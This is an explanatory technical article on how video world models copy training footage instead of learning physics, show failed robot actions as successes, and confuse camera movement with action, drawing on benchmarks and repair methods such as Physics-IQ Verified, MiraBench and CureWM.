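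Mirroring clips left to right enlarges a training set without new filming, but it can also add misleading cases. Kang and colleagues tested its effect on a model trained on balls moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4. When all the training balls moved right, slower test balls sped up toward the trained range. When the training set also included mirrored clips, some slow balls moving right suddenly reversed direction. The researchers suggest that a mirrored clip was the model's closest match. But a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so the match must depend on some other measure of closeness.

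### What newer models show

Kang's models were small and were trained only on simple drawn shapes. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, applies the finding to robotics and gives the same order of properties, but it adds no new test. Repeating the blue-ball test on a commercial generator would be difficult because the tester would need to know which combinations its training footage lacks.

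Tests show that newer generators still fail where copying would be expected to fail. *Physion-Eval* (2026) finds realistic motion in flames, sunsets and slow views of still objects, but not in collisions or irreversible changes. In its examples, dropped plates stay whole and an object crushed in a hydraulic press partly recovers its shape. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that models generally do worse when a scene combines several laws, with the result of one as the starting point for the next. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tests eight generators on 40 measured tasks and also finds that video can be smooth without being physically correct.

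*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the best-known benchmark of this kind. It covers solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets in 66 real experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives the start of a recording and has to produce the next five seconds.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked this benchmark and corrected 57.6 percent of its samples. Some text prompts were unclear or wrong, and some recordings contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. In the corrected version, the score for each sample is

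score = ¼ × (S/S′ + T/T′ + W/W′ + E′/E).

S measures how well the generated and real videos agree on where something moves, T on where and when, and W on where and how much. E is the difference between their pixels. Primed letters are the same measures taken between the two real recordings, and each ratio is capped at 1. A generated video therefore scores 100 percent if it matches the first recording as closely as the second recording does.

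The corrections changed the ranking of the six models that Rädsch and colleagues tested. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third. Its score dropped the most when they removed movement unrelated to the experiments, so part of its lead had come from that movement. Small score differences on the older version therefore deserve little weight.

In a September 2026 comparison of 17 models, StrucPhysVideo, a model with about 30 billion parameters, scored highest on the corrected version, with 45.5 percent. The result comes from the developers' own report, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026). Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super came second, 2.8 points behind. Even the leading models are far from matching a second recording, but the reason isn't clear from the score alone. A model may have trained on many clips of magnets without learning a rule for them, or it may have trained on hardly any.

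### Random games and championship games

Board games make the cause easier to study because their rules are exact. Vafa and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained on written records of Othello, a game played with disks on an 8-by-8 board. One model had learned from human championship games and the other from synthetic games of random legal moves. The two performed similarly on the usual test, which counts how often the predicted next move is legal.

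Vafa and colleagues added two tests of coherence. The first uses two different openings that lead to the same board. Since the rules depend only on the board, the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sampled 30 continuations in which the model gave every move at least 1 percent probability after one opening. The model failed if any move in those continuations fell below 1 percent after the other opening.

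The second test uses openings that lead to different boards, where some continuations are legal on one and illegal on the other. It measures how many of these differences the model reproduces, and how many of the differences in its output are real. The researchers also replaced some of the model's moves with other legal ones, called detours, and checked whether it could finish the game without breaking a rule.

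| Test | Model trained on championship games | Model trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Real differences between boards recognized | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Differences made that are real | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Games finished legally, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Games finished legally, 1% of moves replaced | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Games finished legally, 10% of moves replaced | 0.05 | 0.97 |

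The score of zero on the first test may overstate the fault. A champion's opening moves can reveal a style of play, so there is some reason for a model of human games to predict different continuations from the same board. The detours are better evidence because only illegal moves are counted.

Strong players avoid bad moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) explain in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that a model trained to predict the next move in their games therefore can't distinguish a bad move from an illegal one, since both are missing from the records. Similarly, footage alone doesn't show whether an event is missing because it can't happen or because nobody filmed it or kept the clip.

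This doesn't mean that random data are always better. In Vafa's related experiment with taxi routes in Manhattan, the model trained on random routes also did better, but it had 91 million routes, while the model trained on shortest routes had 2.9 million. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on different amounts of data and had each model play an opponent that chose the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. With 500,000 training games, the kind of data made no difference. Models trained on human games and models trained on random games both made an illegal move in 99.8 percent of matches when they sampled from their four most likely moves.

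With more data, the model trained on human games seemed to do better than the one trained on random games. When the models always played their most likely move, the one trained on 16 million human games failed in about 39 percent of matches, and the one trained on 10 million random games failed in 97 percent. These matches began with openings from each model's own training set. When the human-game model had to start after 30 random moves by each side, its failure rate rose to 86 percent. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that its habit of playing good moves had kept the earlier matches close to positions from its training data.

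Evidence also suggests that such models contain more of the rules than their moves show. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board layout from the internal features of seven language models with up to 99 percent accuracy. But a model may encode the board without using it. When Balogh and Jelasity decoded the board from their chess models, most of the illegal moves by models with large training sets were also illegal on the decoded board.

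### Can more data close the gap?

Many developers expect larger models and more varied footage to solve the problem, and several of these results support that expectation. Kang's failure rate on new combinations fell from 67 to 10 percent when the number of training combinations rose to 60. A smaller model trained on the same 60 failed in 24 percent of cases. Larger data sets consistently made the chess models harder to trick. *StrucPhysVideo* reports higher Physics-IQ scores after training on captions that describe contact, deformation and other physical changes.

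Commercial generators also do better than open ones. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3 scored well above Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-14B. The four models averaged 0.93 for showing the right objects but only 0.57 for physics. This comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of better footage or training methods, and the automatic physics scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with human ratings.

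A model trained on internet video has seen slow and fast objects of many kinds, so a single speed or size will rarely be new to it. The gap experiments suggest that it doesn't need to see every value, as long as its examples are close enough together and reach the extremes. The important factor is coverage, meaning how densely the training data sample a given region of situations and actions. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of the data, not just the volume. However, their experiment used 100,000 clips for every combination, so adding variety also added volume.

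The difficulty is the number of combinations, since ten properties with ten possible values each make ten billion. Kang's model still failed in 18 percent of test videos after training on 30 of only 70 combinations. More footage should make errors rarer in ordinary scenes, but it helps less once training has led a policy into situations that nobody recorded.

### Testing beyond familiar scenes

An audit will miss this fault if its test scenes come from the same kind of footage as the training data. Kang's model would have passed such an audit with an error of 0.012, and the chess models with large training sets made legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time on games like those in their training data. In a maze experiment described later, a world model redrew unfamiliar mazes as familiar ones.

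A better audit starts from an ordinary scene and changes one property at a time, well beyond its usual range. For a rolling ball, the tester could try many starting speeds and plot the generated speed against them. If the model has learned inertia, the points lie on a diagonal line. If it copies, the generated speeds cluster around those in its training footage, as they did around the two groups in Kang's gap experiment. This works even when the developer hasn't disclosed the footage, because the plot shows where the generated speed stops following the starting speed.

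Properties that shouldn't affect motion are even easier to check. A red ball and a blue ball of the same size, released in the same way, should follow the same path, so the tester can compare the two videos without knowing the true path. Chu and colleagues count responding to deliberate changes like this among the capabilities that separate a world model from a generic predictor.

The text prompt must not state the outcome being tested. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the prompt mentioned that it falls. The pictures must also contain enough information to determine the outcome. Kang and colleagues found that when a ball and a gap differ in width by about a pixel, the model can't tell whether the ball fits through. Such a failure isn't evidence that the model hasn't learned the physical law.

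Test length is another property to vary. Many of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. A generated world could likewise behave correctly for the length of a typical clip and fail later, while the agent is still acting in it.

Changing one property at a time can miss faults that appear only when two properties are unusual at once, such as when a heavy object is also moving fast. Testing five properties at ten values each takes 50 rollouts if the properties vary one at a time, 1,000 if they vary in pairs, and 100,000 for all combinations. A team about to train a robot in the world could probably test every pair, but that may not be enough. The six combinations in Kang's smallest training set already included every pair of object types, and the model trained on that set failed most often.

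## Failed actions shown as successes

Success bias, which some papers call optimism bias, is a world model's tendency to show an action succeeding when in reality it would fail. In an example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a real robot gripper closes but misses a piece of fruit. When the researchers gave a world model the same first picture and motor commands, it generated a convincing video of the gripper picking up the fruit.

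An agent training in such a world could earn a reward for a missed grasp. It would also rarely see an empty gripper after a miss, so it would have little chance to learn to try again.

### Replaying real attempts

Checking picture quality would not catch the false lift, because nothing in the video looks wrong. Duan and colleagues therefore compared each generated video with a recording of the real outcome of the same actions. They gave the models the first camera frame and all the recorded actions, and the models generated the rest of the video.

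The test set has 335 episodes, of which 160 show AgiBot's G2 robot, 75 a two-armed robot called YAM, and 100 human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. A trained policy controlled the robot in 60 of the G2 episodes, and people did the rest. Each human-operated episode lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, about 40 percent of which fail.

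The benchmark has four measures, each scored from 0 to 100:

- Physical state correctness is the share of conditions, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", that hold at the end of each attempt. A vision-language model judges them against the real outcome.
- Interaction spatial alignment measures how close the arm and the objects stay to their real positions.
- Key interaction area fidelity compares the appearance of the arm and the objects with the recording.
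- Multi-view action coherence checks that the arm is in the right place from all three cameras at once.

People who compared pairs of videos agreed with these measures 88 to 93 percent of the time.

Duan and colleagues tested seven models. Before the tests, they trained the robot models further on robot recordings. In the G2 recordings, about 20 percent of the attempts failed or went poorly. The table shows the results for the human-operated G2 episodes.

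| Model | Outcome correct, first 30 s | Outcome correct, full episode | Positions, first 30 s | Positions, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |

About 40 percent of the attempts fail, so if each attempt had a single yes-or-no condition, a model that always showed success would be right about 60 percent of the time. Using that as a rough baseline, GE-Sim 2.0 scores about 60 percent over full episodes, and the other four models score well below it.

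All the models got worse as the episodes went on. GE-Sim 2.0's average over the three single-camera measures fell from 86.1 for the first 10 seconds to 63.4 for the first 120 seconds, and the other models ended between 26.7 and 35.1. One wrong outcome can also cause later ones. If the model wrongly shows a fruit landing in the bowl, that fruit is no longer on the table for the next attempt.

Every model placed the arm more accurately than the object. In the first 30 seconds of the G2 episodes, IRASim scored 78.8 for the arm's position and 29.1 for the object's, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's path depends on whether the gripper is holding it. A developer who checks only that the generated robot follows its commands would miss errors in the object's position.

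The model also shows some successful actions as failures. In one episode, it left a drawer open although the real robot had closed it. The outcome scores count both kinds of error, so they don't measure success bias separately.

### How selection inflates success

Success bias can start with the choice of which recordings to keep. The wet glass example assumed that a laboratory kept every success, but some successes get lost too. In another invented example, a robot really succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts, and its developers keep 95 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, they keep 570 of the 600 successes and 80 of the 400 failures, so the success rate in the data is

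570 / (570 + 80) = 88 percent.

The same rule works for any success rate if it is written as odds, meaning successes per failure:

odds in the data = true odds × (share of successes kept / share of failures kept).

Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. It raises a true success rate of 20 percent to 54 percent, and one of 90 percent to 98 percent. The weak robot's measured rate is therefore 34 points too high, while the strong robot's is only 8 points too high.

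This calculation assumes that the picture and the commands don't reveal whether an attempt will work, so it doesn't apply to a command that always fails. If a gripper closes three centimeters to the left of a fruit, it misses every time, so however many recordings of that command the developers delete, the rest still show misses. But deleting them leaves so few examples that the model may have to rely on the most similar recordings it has, and most of those show successes.

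### When a model can ignore the action

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that if the recordings contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores the action can fit the recorded outcomes exactly as well as one that uses it. This is because the situation already determines the action. Fitting the recordings therefore wouldn't prevent a model from ignoring the action, though the proof doesn't show that real models do so.

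Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, looked for signs of it in models that had learned from expert behavior. In one of their environments, Push-T, an agent has to push a block to a target. An expert who is far from the block usually moves toward it, so a model can do well on the recordings by predicting what usually happens next:

p(next view | view) = sum over actions of p(next view | view, action) × p(action | view).

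The left side doesn't depend on the action the agent chooses. If the expert nearly always takes the same action from a given position, the formula is almost right for the recordings but wrong for an agent that takes a different action.

Nam and colleagues replaced the recorded action with other actions and measured how much the prediction changed. Across four environments, the prediction changed less in situations where the expert's goal left little choice of action. This fits the idea that the models partly predict the expert's behavior instead of the action's effect, but it doesn't prove an error, since some actions do make little difference.

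They then set eight new tasks in the same environments. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to keep away from the block instead of pushing it. Each position and each action was familiar on its own, but many of the combinations were rare in the expert recordings. Some of the tested models received the exact positions of all objects instead of pictures, so poor vision couldn't explain their errors. On tasks with free movement, these models planned at least as well as before. On tasks that involved handling objects, where a robot needs to know whether its grasp has worked, their planning got worse and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand.

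### Making robots fail on purpose

*MiraBench*, whose ratings of falling fruit came up earlier, also tests for success bias. Its developers took commands that complete a task and changed them in one of six ways:

- halving the strength of the grip;
- releasing the object while the robot is carrying it;
- opening the hand too early by shifting its timing;
- shaking the arms during contact;
- tilting the wrists by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees;
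- enlarging the arm's movements by 30 percent so that it overshoots.

They define the bias as the share of failing commands for which the model shows a success. The benchmark reports failure preservation, which is 100 percent minus the bias. Some models take text instead of motor commands, so the developers also described each failure in words. The table shows nine of the 12 configurations. "+ GR-1" marks further training on demonstrations from GR-1, a humanoid robot.

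| Model | Input | Ordinary tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | commands | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B + GR-1 | commands | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | commands | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B + GR-1 | commands | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos 14B + GR-1 | commands | 54.0% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos 14B + GR-1 | text | 76.0% | 30.8% |
| Wan 2.1 14B | text | 58.0% | 87.2% |
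| Happy Horse | text | 96.0% | 56.4% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | text | 100.0% | 35.9% |

After training on GR-1 demonstrations, the smaller DreamDojo completed far more ordinary tasks but preserved fewer than half as many failures. *MiraBench* attributes this to the demonstrations being mostly successes. The larger DreamDojo preserved few failures both before and after this training. The failure scores in the table all match whole numbers of cases out of 39, so the samples were probably small, and the smaller model's drop would be from 19 preserved failures to 9.

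The results for general video generators are hard to compare with those for robot models. A text prompt might describe the failure itself, such as the robot "releases its grip prematurely", while a model given a list of joint angles has to predict the consequence. Wan 2.1 may also have scored high because it often failed to produce a recognizable success at all. In a pilot study, annotators found only 6.9 percent of its videos physically plausible.

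The score may also count a different fault, in which the video barely changes when the commands do. Ignoring a change of action is serious in a training world, but it differs from inventing a success. DreamDojo 14B completed only 18 percent of ordinary tasks, yet by this score, it showed a success for 87 percent of the failing commands. The two figures come from separate tests, but the gap suggests that the evaluator counts both faults.

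More seriously, some of the successes that *MiraBench* counts as hallucinations may have been correct. Its developers assumed that each change to the commands would make the task fail, but they didn't run the changed commands on a robot. Xu and colleagues ran changes of the same six kinds in LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks, and 1,196 of the 1,680 changed runs still succeeded. Even at the strongest setting, overshooting caused only 8 failures in 56 runs. The robots, tasks and strengths differed from *MiraBench*'s, so this doesn't mean that most of its assumed failures would have succeeded.

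### What a repair changed

Xu and colleagues use their executed runs to repair existing world models, in a method they call CureWM. They take a successful demonstration, keep its actions up to a chosen moment, and change the rest by different amounts. They run each version in a simulator or on a real robot and record what happens. They then train the model further on the failures, the runs that still succeeded, and the original data, without changing its design.

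One of the models, Cosmos Policy, predicts how well an action will turn out as a value between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues considered a failed action to be rated a success if its value was above 0.5. They compared the repaired model with one trained further for just as long on only the original data. All the new runs in the repair data came from the Goal group of tasks.

| Task group | Training | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as failures | AUROC |
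|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | original data | 79.6% | 31.0% | 0.495 |
| Goal | CureWM | 30.2% | 38.0% | 0.743 |
| Spatial | original data | 64.0% | 36.3% | 0.522 |
| Spatial | CureWM | 47.7% | 35.0% | 0.629 |
| Object | original data | 53.9% | 57.4% | 0.466 |
| Object | CureWM | 37.4% | 59.4% | 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | original data | 2.5% | 99.1% | 0.483 |
| LIBERO-10 | CureWM | 2.5% | 99.4% | 0.493 |

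AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Before the repair, the values contained almost no information about which actions would work. Afterwards they were informative for the Goal tasks and somewhat informative for two other groups. Four separately trained versions of the repaired model rated between 30 and 43 percent of the Goal failures as successes, and the table shows the best of them. Most of the test demonstrations had also appeared in the original training data, but their changed versions had not.

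A low rate of false successes can be misleading if the model gives nearly everything a low value. This happened in the LIBERO-10 rows, where only 2.5 percent of failures got a high value, but almost none of the successes did either.

Xu and colleagues produced a similar effect deliberately by labeling every changed run a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model rated 10.3 percent of the failures in its training set as successes, compared with 16.9 percent for the properly repaired model, so it looked less biased. But its average value for successful actions was only 0.147, so an agent training with it would get little reward for doing the task correctly.

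The kind of failure in the data mattered too. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures from the changed demonstrations with training on 140 failures produced by a policy, using the same successful runs and the same amount of training. Successful actions scored on average 0.124 higher than failed ones with the changed demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher with the policy's failures. A changed demonstration starts the same way as a successful one, so the model can learn what difference the later action made. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, which may account for part of the gap.

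For models that predict only video, Xu and colleagues compared the final generated picture with recordings of both outcomes:

score = distance to the recorded failure − distance to the recorded success.

A positive score means the picture looks more like the success. On a real robot arm that picked up and placed a cup, 27 of 30 failed actions had a positive score after training on successes alone, and 10 of 30 did after the repair. Three people judged 15 of the failed actions without knowing which model had made each video. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 videos from the unrepaired model and none from the repaired one. The repair for the cup didn't clearly carry over to picking up a cube.

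The repair did not make the robots better at their tasks. In LIBERO, average task success was 96.80 percent with further training on the original data and 96.55 percent with the repair. In RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, one version of the repair reduced drawer opening from 28 successes in 30 to 17, and door closing from 30 to 23. Cosmos Policy chooses actions as well as predicting outcomes, so training on failed runs may also have taught it to imitate them. When Xu and colleagues removed the failed actions from the imitation part of the training, drawer opening rose to 20 successes and door closing to 30. They acknowledge that better predictions "do not establish improved control", and they did not test whether the repaired models rank policies better.

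### Choosing actions from generated videos

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) measures how much bad predictions harm a planner's decisions. The planner generates a video for each candidate action and selects the action whose video ends closest to the goal. In the paper's opening example, one model's sharp video shows the tip of a robot arm reaching its target, but the real arm misses when it carries out the same action. Another model's blurred video leads the planner to the best action.

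A decision's regret is the difference between the expected result of the best available action and that of the chosen one, scaled so that 0 means the planner chose the best action and 1 is the average for a random choice. In a simulated task where a robot pushes blocks across a table, decisions were worse on average when the videos looked better. The 22 percent of decisions whose videos had the best picture quality had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

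Kim and colleagues propose a different test, which they call a certificate (their method, CURE, is unrelated to CureWM). It compares the planner with a fixed alternative action:

certificate = predicted gain over the alternative − model error × coverage gap.

The coverage gap measures how differently the planner and the alternative depend on actions that are rare in the training data. If the gap is large, the planner should be trusted only when its predicted gain is also large. The 22 percent of decisions that passed this test had a regret of 0.06, and the rest had 0.38.

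A bad planner improved most when the missing actions were added to its training data. When only 0.5 percent of the training clips departed from the demonstrator's usual action, regret was 0.73. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced it to 0.29, while adding 300 clips of ordinary behavior reduced it to 0.38. Generating videos for 128 candidate actions instead of 16 didn't help, because the model had been trained no better on the additional ones. A search over many actions can also favor the one the model overrates most, as reinforcement learning does when it exploits a model's errors.

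The study covers wrong predictions in general, not just false successes. Most of its models had 28 million parameters and learned only from the team's own clips, but the result also held in CogVideoX-2B, a larger generator with general pretraining. There, regret was 0.016 for decisions that passed and 0.245 for the others.

### Can a biased world still rank policies?

Developers often need to know only which of several policies is best. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats a world model as a good evaluator if success rates in its videos rise and fall with the real ones, which it expresses as a correlation:

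ρ = Corr(real success rates, success rates in the world model).

The Veo-based tests of Google's robot policies mentioned earlier are from *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The survey *Robotic Video World Models* concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are still useful for comparing policies.

Some of the reported agreement between success rates in generated videos and in real sessions is very close. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replayed the actions of six policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard for robot policies, in a world model that had also learned from failures. The actions came from 90 real sessions, and GPT-5 judged which of the 540 generated videos showed a success. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. *OSCAR* (2026) also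 reports a significant correlation for seven RoboArena policies over 65 sessions.

A high correlation doesn't rule out success bias. In the selection example, true success rates of 20, 60 and 90 percent became 54, 88 and 98. The order is the same and the correlation is still 0.98, but the rates are 23 points too high on average. A developer could pick the right policy from these numbers and still overestimate how often it will work.

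*DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar pattern in a robot world model before correcting it. Its tests compared generated outcomes with those of a conventional simulator for four policies. The best-fitting line for the uncorrected model was

generated success rate = 0.919 × true rate + 0.087.

By this formula, a policy with a true success rate of 10 percent appears to succeed 18 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 90 percent appears to succeed 91 percent of the time. The excess came mostly from failed grasps that the model showed as successful. After the model was trained on alternative actions and their outcomes, the average error fell from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks were easier in both world models it tested than on the real robot, but it compared only three policies, with five real runs per task.

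A world model can rank policies wrongly when they fail in different ways. In a hypothetical case, policy A succeeds half the time and otherwise misses the object by a centimeter. Policy B succeeds 60 percent of the time and otherwise stops before reaching the object. If the world model turns 60 percent of A's near misses into successes but shows B's failures correctly, A scores 80 percent and B scores 60, so the developer deploys the worse policy. This is one way the misranking that Wu and colleagues warn about could happen.

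Replaying recorded actions may also make the test easier than real use. After a missed grasp, a real robot may try again, and the recorded commands include that second attempt, which gives the world model some evidence that the first one failed. A policy acting inside the generated world sees the false success and moves on to the next step, so its later commands would not correct the mistake.

### Web video or robot demonstrations?

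A robot world model's tendency to show failed actions as successes may come from training on web video, robot demonstrations, or both. These studies differ in which source they can identify.

| Study | What the tested models learned from | What the comparison can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Various earlier training, then mostly robot recordings | Wrong outcomes, but not which data caused them |
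| *MiraBench* | DreamDojo with and without GR-1 demonstrations | The effect of adding robot demonstrations |
| Xu and colleagues | Existing robot models, with and without executed changes | Whether new robot data reduce the bias, but not where it began |
| Nam and colleagues | Expert behavior in simulated environments | The effect of expert behavior, even without pictures |
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly the team's own clips | The effect of missing actions |

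The evidence against robot demonstrations is stronger than the evidence against web video. In *AnyGoal*, the models that received exact object positions were not trained on web video, yet they still failed when an agent departed from the expert's habits. DreamDojo's score also dropped after GR-1 training, which supports the same conclusion, although the drop appeared at only one model size.

None of the studies isolates the contribution of web video, and it isn't obvious whether that footage would make a model more or less likely to show failed actions as successes. People post successful trick shots, but they also post spectacular falls and crashes. Dull failures, such as a hand slipping off a jar lid, may be posted least often, and they are closest to what a robot needs to learn about. One test would be to train the same generator on two sets of web clips that differ only in their share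 of failures, give both versions the same robot training, and then replay failed robot actions in each.

### Finding the bias before training

Developers can test for success bias before any agent trains in the world, because they don't need a finished policy to produce failed actions. They can replay real failures alongside successes that began from the same situation, then count the failures shown as successes and the successes shown as failures. Each failure needs to come from an actual run, because changing a command doesn't always make the action fail. When Xu and colleagues made fairly large changes to the commands for the cup task, 33 of the 140 runs on the real arm still succeeded.

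A model that passes such a test on familiar failures may still do poorly on new ones. Xu and colleagues repeated their repair while leaving out one type of failure at a time, then tested the model on the missing type. It improved somewhat on weak grips and early releases. For tilted wrists, false successes fell in one test group but rose from 58 to 70 percent in the other.

The original training data for Cosmos Policy contained 300 failed runs among 2,000 recordings, but the model rated about 80 percent of the Goal failures as successes. Showing it those same failures more often barely changed the figure. Rather than counting only failures, it would be more useful to count the situations in which the recordings show one action succeeding and a different action failing. Robot logs make this possible, but most web video doesn't, because it has no record of the actions.

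## Camera movement mistaken for action

Developers who want to train an action-conditioned model on web video usually label the video with latent actions, which are codes that an encoder infers. These codes can pick up the camera's movement because of how the encoder learns them.

The first Genie paper (2024) used latent actions to turn video into worlds a user can control. These latent actions are discrete, meaning each comes from a fixed list (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*).

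### How a latent action works

The method trains two networks together:

1. An encoder receives two neighboring frames and outputs a code.
2. A bottleneck limits how much the code can contain. If the encoder has to pick from a list of eight codes, for example, each code holds only three bits, which is far too little to describe a picture.
3. A decoder receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the second frame.
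4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error:

error = ‖predicted second frame − real second frame‖².

The decoder already has the first frame, so the code is most useful if it describes the change, and it doesn't need to describe the room. When an arm is the only thing moving, the best code describes the arm's movement, and the same code can come to mean "move right" in many rooms.

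Once the encoder is trained, developers can use it to label any amount of video, then train a world model on those labels instead of real actions. To connect the model to a robot, they need some recordings with logged commands, which show how each command corresponds to the labels.

But the error formula has no term for the person or the robot, so anything that helps predict the second frame can end up in the code, including camera shake, a cut to another angle, a passing car or someone else's arm.

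### A camera that follows the hand

Suppose a cooking channel films a person reaching for ingredients. In a 320-by-240-pixel frame, a reach to the right changes 3,000 pixels, and a camera pan changes 40,000.

If reaches and pans happen independently, each half of the time, an encoder with only two codes can't represent both. Codes that distinguish "pan" from "no pan" let the decoder predict 40,000 pixels correctly, about 13 times as many as codes for the reach would. Training therefore favors the pan, and the codes contain no information about the hand.

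Suppose the camera always pans right when the hand reaches right. A single code then covers both movements, and more footage of the same kind can't separate them. A world model trained with this code will move the hand and the view together.

Camera movement in a generated world could mislead a robot whose real camera is bolted to the wall. In the generated world, a cup on the right of the picture drifts toward the center as the arm reaches for it. A policy could learn to keep reaching until the cup is in the center and then close the gripper. The real camera doesn't move, so the cup would stay on the right and the policy would not close the gripper.

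A partial link between camera movement and action is harder to notice. If the camera follows the hand in 90 percent of the clips, a code that contains only the pan matches the reach 90 percent of the time. A developer who checks how well the codes predict the action would probably consider that a good result.

Camera movement is sometimes a real action, however. In a first-person game, the player chooses where to look, so the code should include turning the view. The same is true of a robot that can turn its head. Treating camera movement as action is a mistake when the agent can't move the camera, or can move it separately from its arm.

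### Adding distractions on purpose

In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) measured how much such movement harms the method. They used four simulated tasks, in which a cheetah and a two-legged walker run, a one-legged hopper hops and a humanoid walks. For each task, they collected 5,000 recordings of trained agents, each 1,000 steps long. They made a plain version of the footage and a version with distractors: one of 60 videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and an agent that changed color.

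The researchers learned latent actions from the unlabeled footage using LAPO, which works like the method described above. They then trained a policy to imitate these latent actions, and used 2 to 128 recordings with real actions to translate the latent actions into motor commands. A score of 1 means that the policy performed as well as one trained on the real actions in all 5,000 recordings.

Making the encoder pick codes from a small fixed list is supposed to force it to keep the action and drop the rest. Nikulin and colleagues argue that such a tight bottleneck can backfire, because background noise may be an easier way to explain the change between frames than the agent's action. The list made results worse even on plain footage. Removing it solved that problem but hardly helped when there were distractors.

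Nikulin and colleagues then redesigned the method to compare frames up to ten steps apart, predict compressed features instead of pixels, and use a code of 8,192 numbers instead of 128. With distractors, this made the codes eight times better, measured by the error of a simple formula that recovers the real action from the code. But the policies' scores only doubled, and were just slightly better than those of policies that had imitated only the few labeled recordings. The researchers think the larger code contains the real action along with a description of everything else that moved, all of which the policy has to imitate.

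Labels helped much more when the researchers used them while the encoder was still learning. For 128 of the recordings, about 2.5 percent, they required the code to predict the real action. The average score rose to 0.44, a little over four times the score without this step.

These policies acted in the original simulator, so the experiment covers the steps from footage to code to behavior but doesn't test a generated world. The researchers also used the real actions to choose their settings, which a developer working with web video couldn't do, so the scores may be higher than the same methods would reach in practice.

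### What theory says about correlated noise

The need for labels has some support in theory. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) ask when video without actions is enough to learn what an agent needs for control. They assume that the world has a limited number of underlying states and that each picture reveals which one the agent is in. Their positive result needs three more assumptions:

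- The video covers every state the agent could reach, and the people in it don't base their actions on irrelevant details such as moving leaves.
- The networks are flexible enough to represent the correct answer.
- Any two states lead to measurably different futures.

If the only noise is independent from frame to frame, like static on a screen, a model that learns to predict future frames will recover the underlying states. The amount of video it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

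The result changes if the noise has a course of its own, like geese walking past in the background. Misra and colleagues prove that there are then worlds in which video alone fails, no matter how much of it there is. Suppose a program learns from video to sort pictures into at most *L* categories, and a policy sees only the category. If

L ≤ 2^(1/(4ε) − 1),

then in some of these worlds the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by more than ε. To guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.01, the program would need more than 2²⁴ categories, or about 17 million. With action labels, the same worlds are learnable from a manageable amount of data.

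They explain the reason with a picture of many identical mazes, of which the agent controls only one. If there are nine mazes, each with ten possible positions, only the agent's own position matters, so ten categories would be enough. But without action labels, nothing in the video shows which maze is the agent's, so the program must track all nine, which takes a billion categories, one for every combination of positions.

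This is a worst case, and Misra and colleagues expect latent actions to work in settings such as 3D games, where the player's action usually explains most of the change in the picture. They also tested other ways of learning from video, in a grid maze and two versions of a shooting game, with ten colored diamonds drifting across the screen. A method that learned to recognize whether two frames came from the same sequence failed completely, perhaps because it could do so just by following the diamonds. Predicting future frames still worked, but much less well in the maze, and it got worse as the diamonds grew. A method that used action labels kept working.

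The proof assumes that the noise moves independently of the agent's actions. The camera that follows the hand breaks this assumption and is arguably a harder case than the geese. Labels can filter out the geese because they don't help predict what the agent did. But labels from the same kind of footage wouldn't remove a pan that always accompanies a reach, because the pan helps predict the reach.

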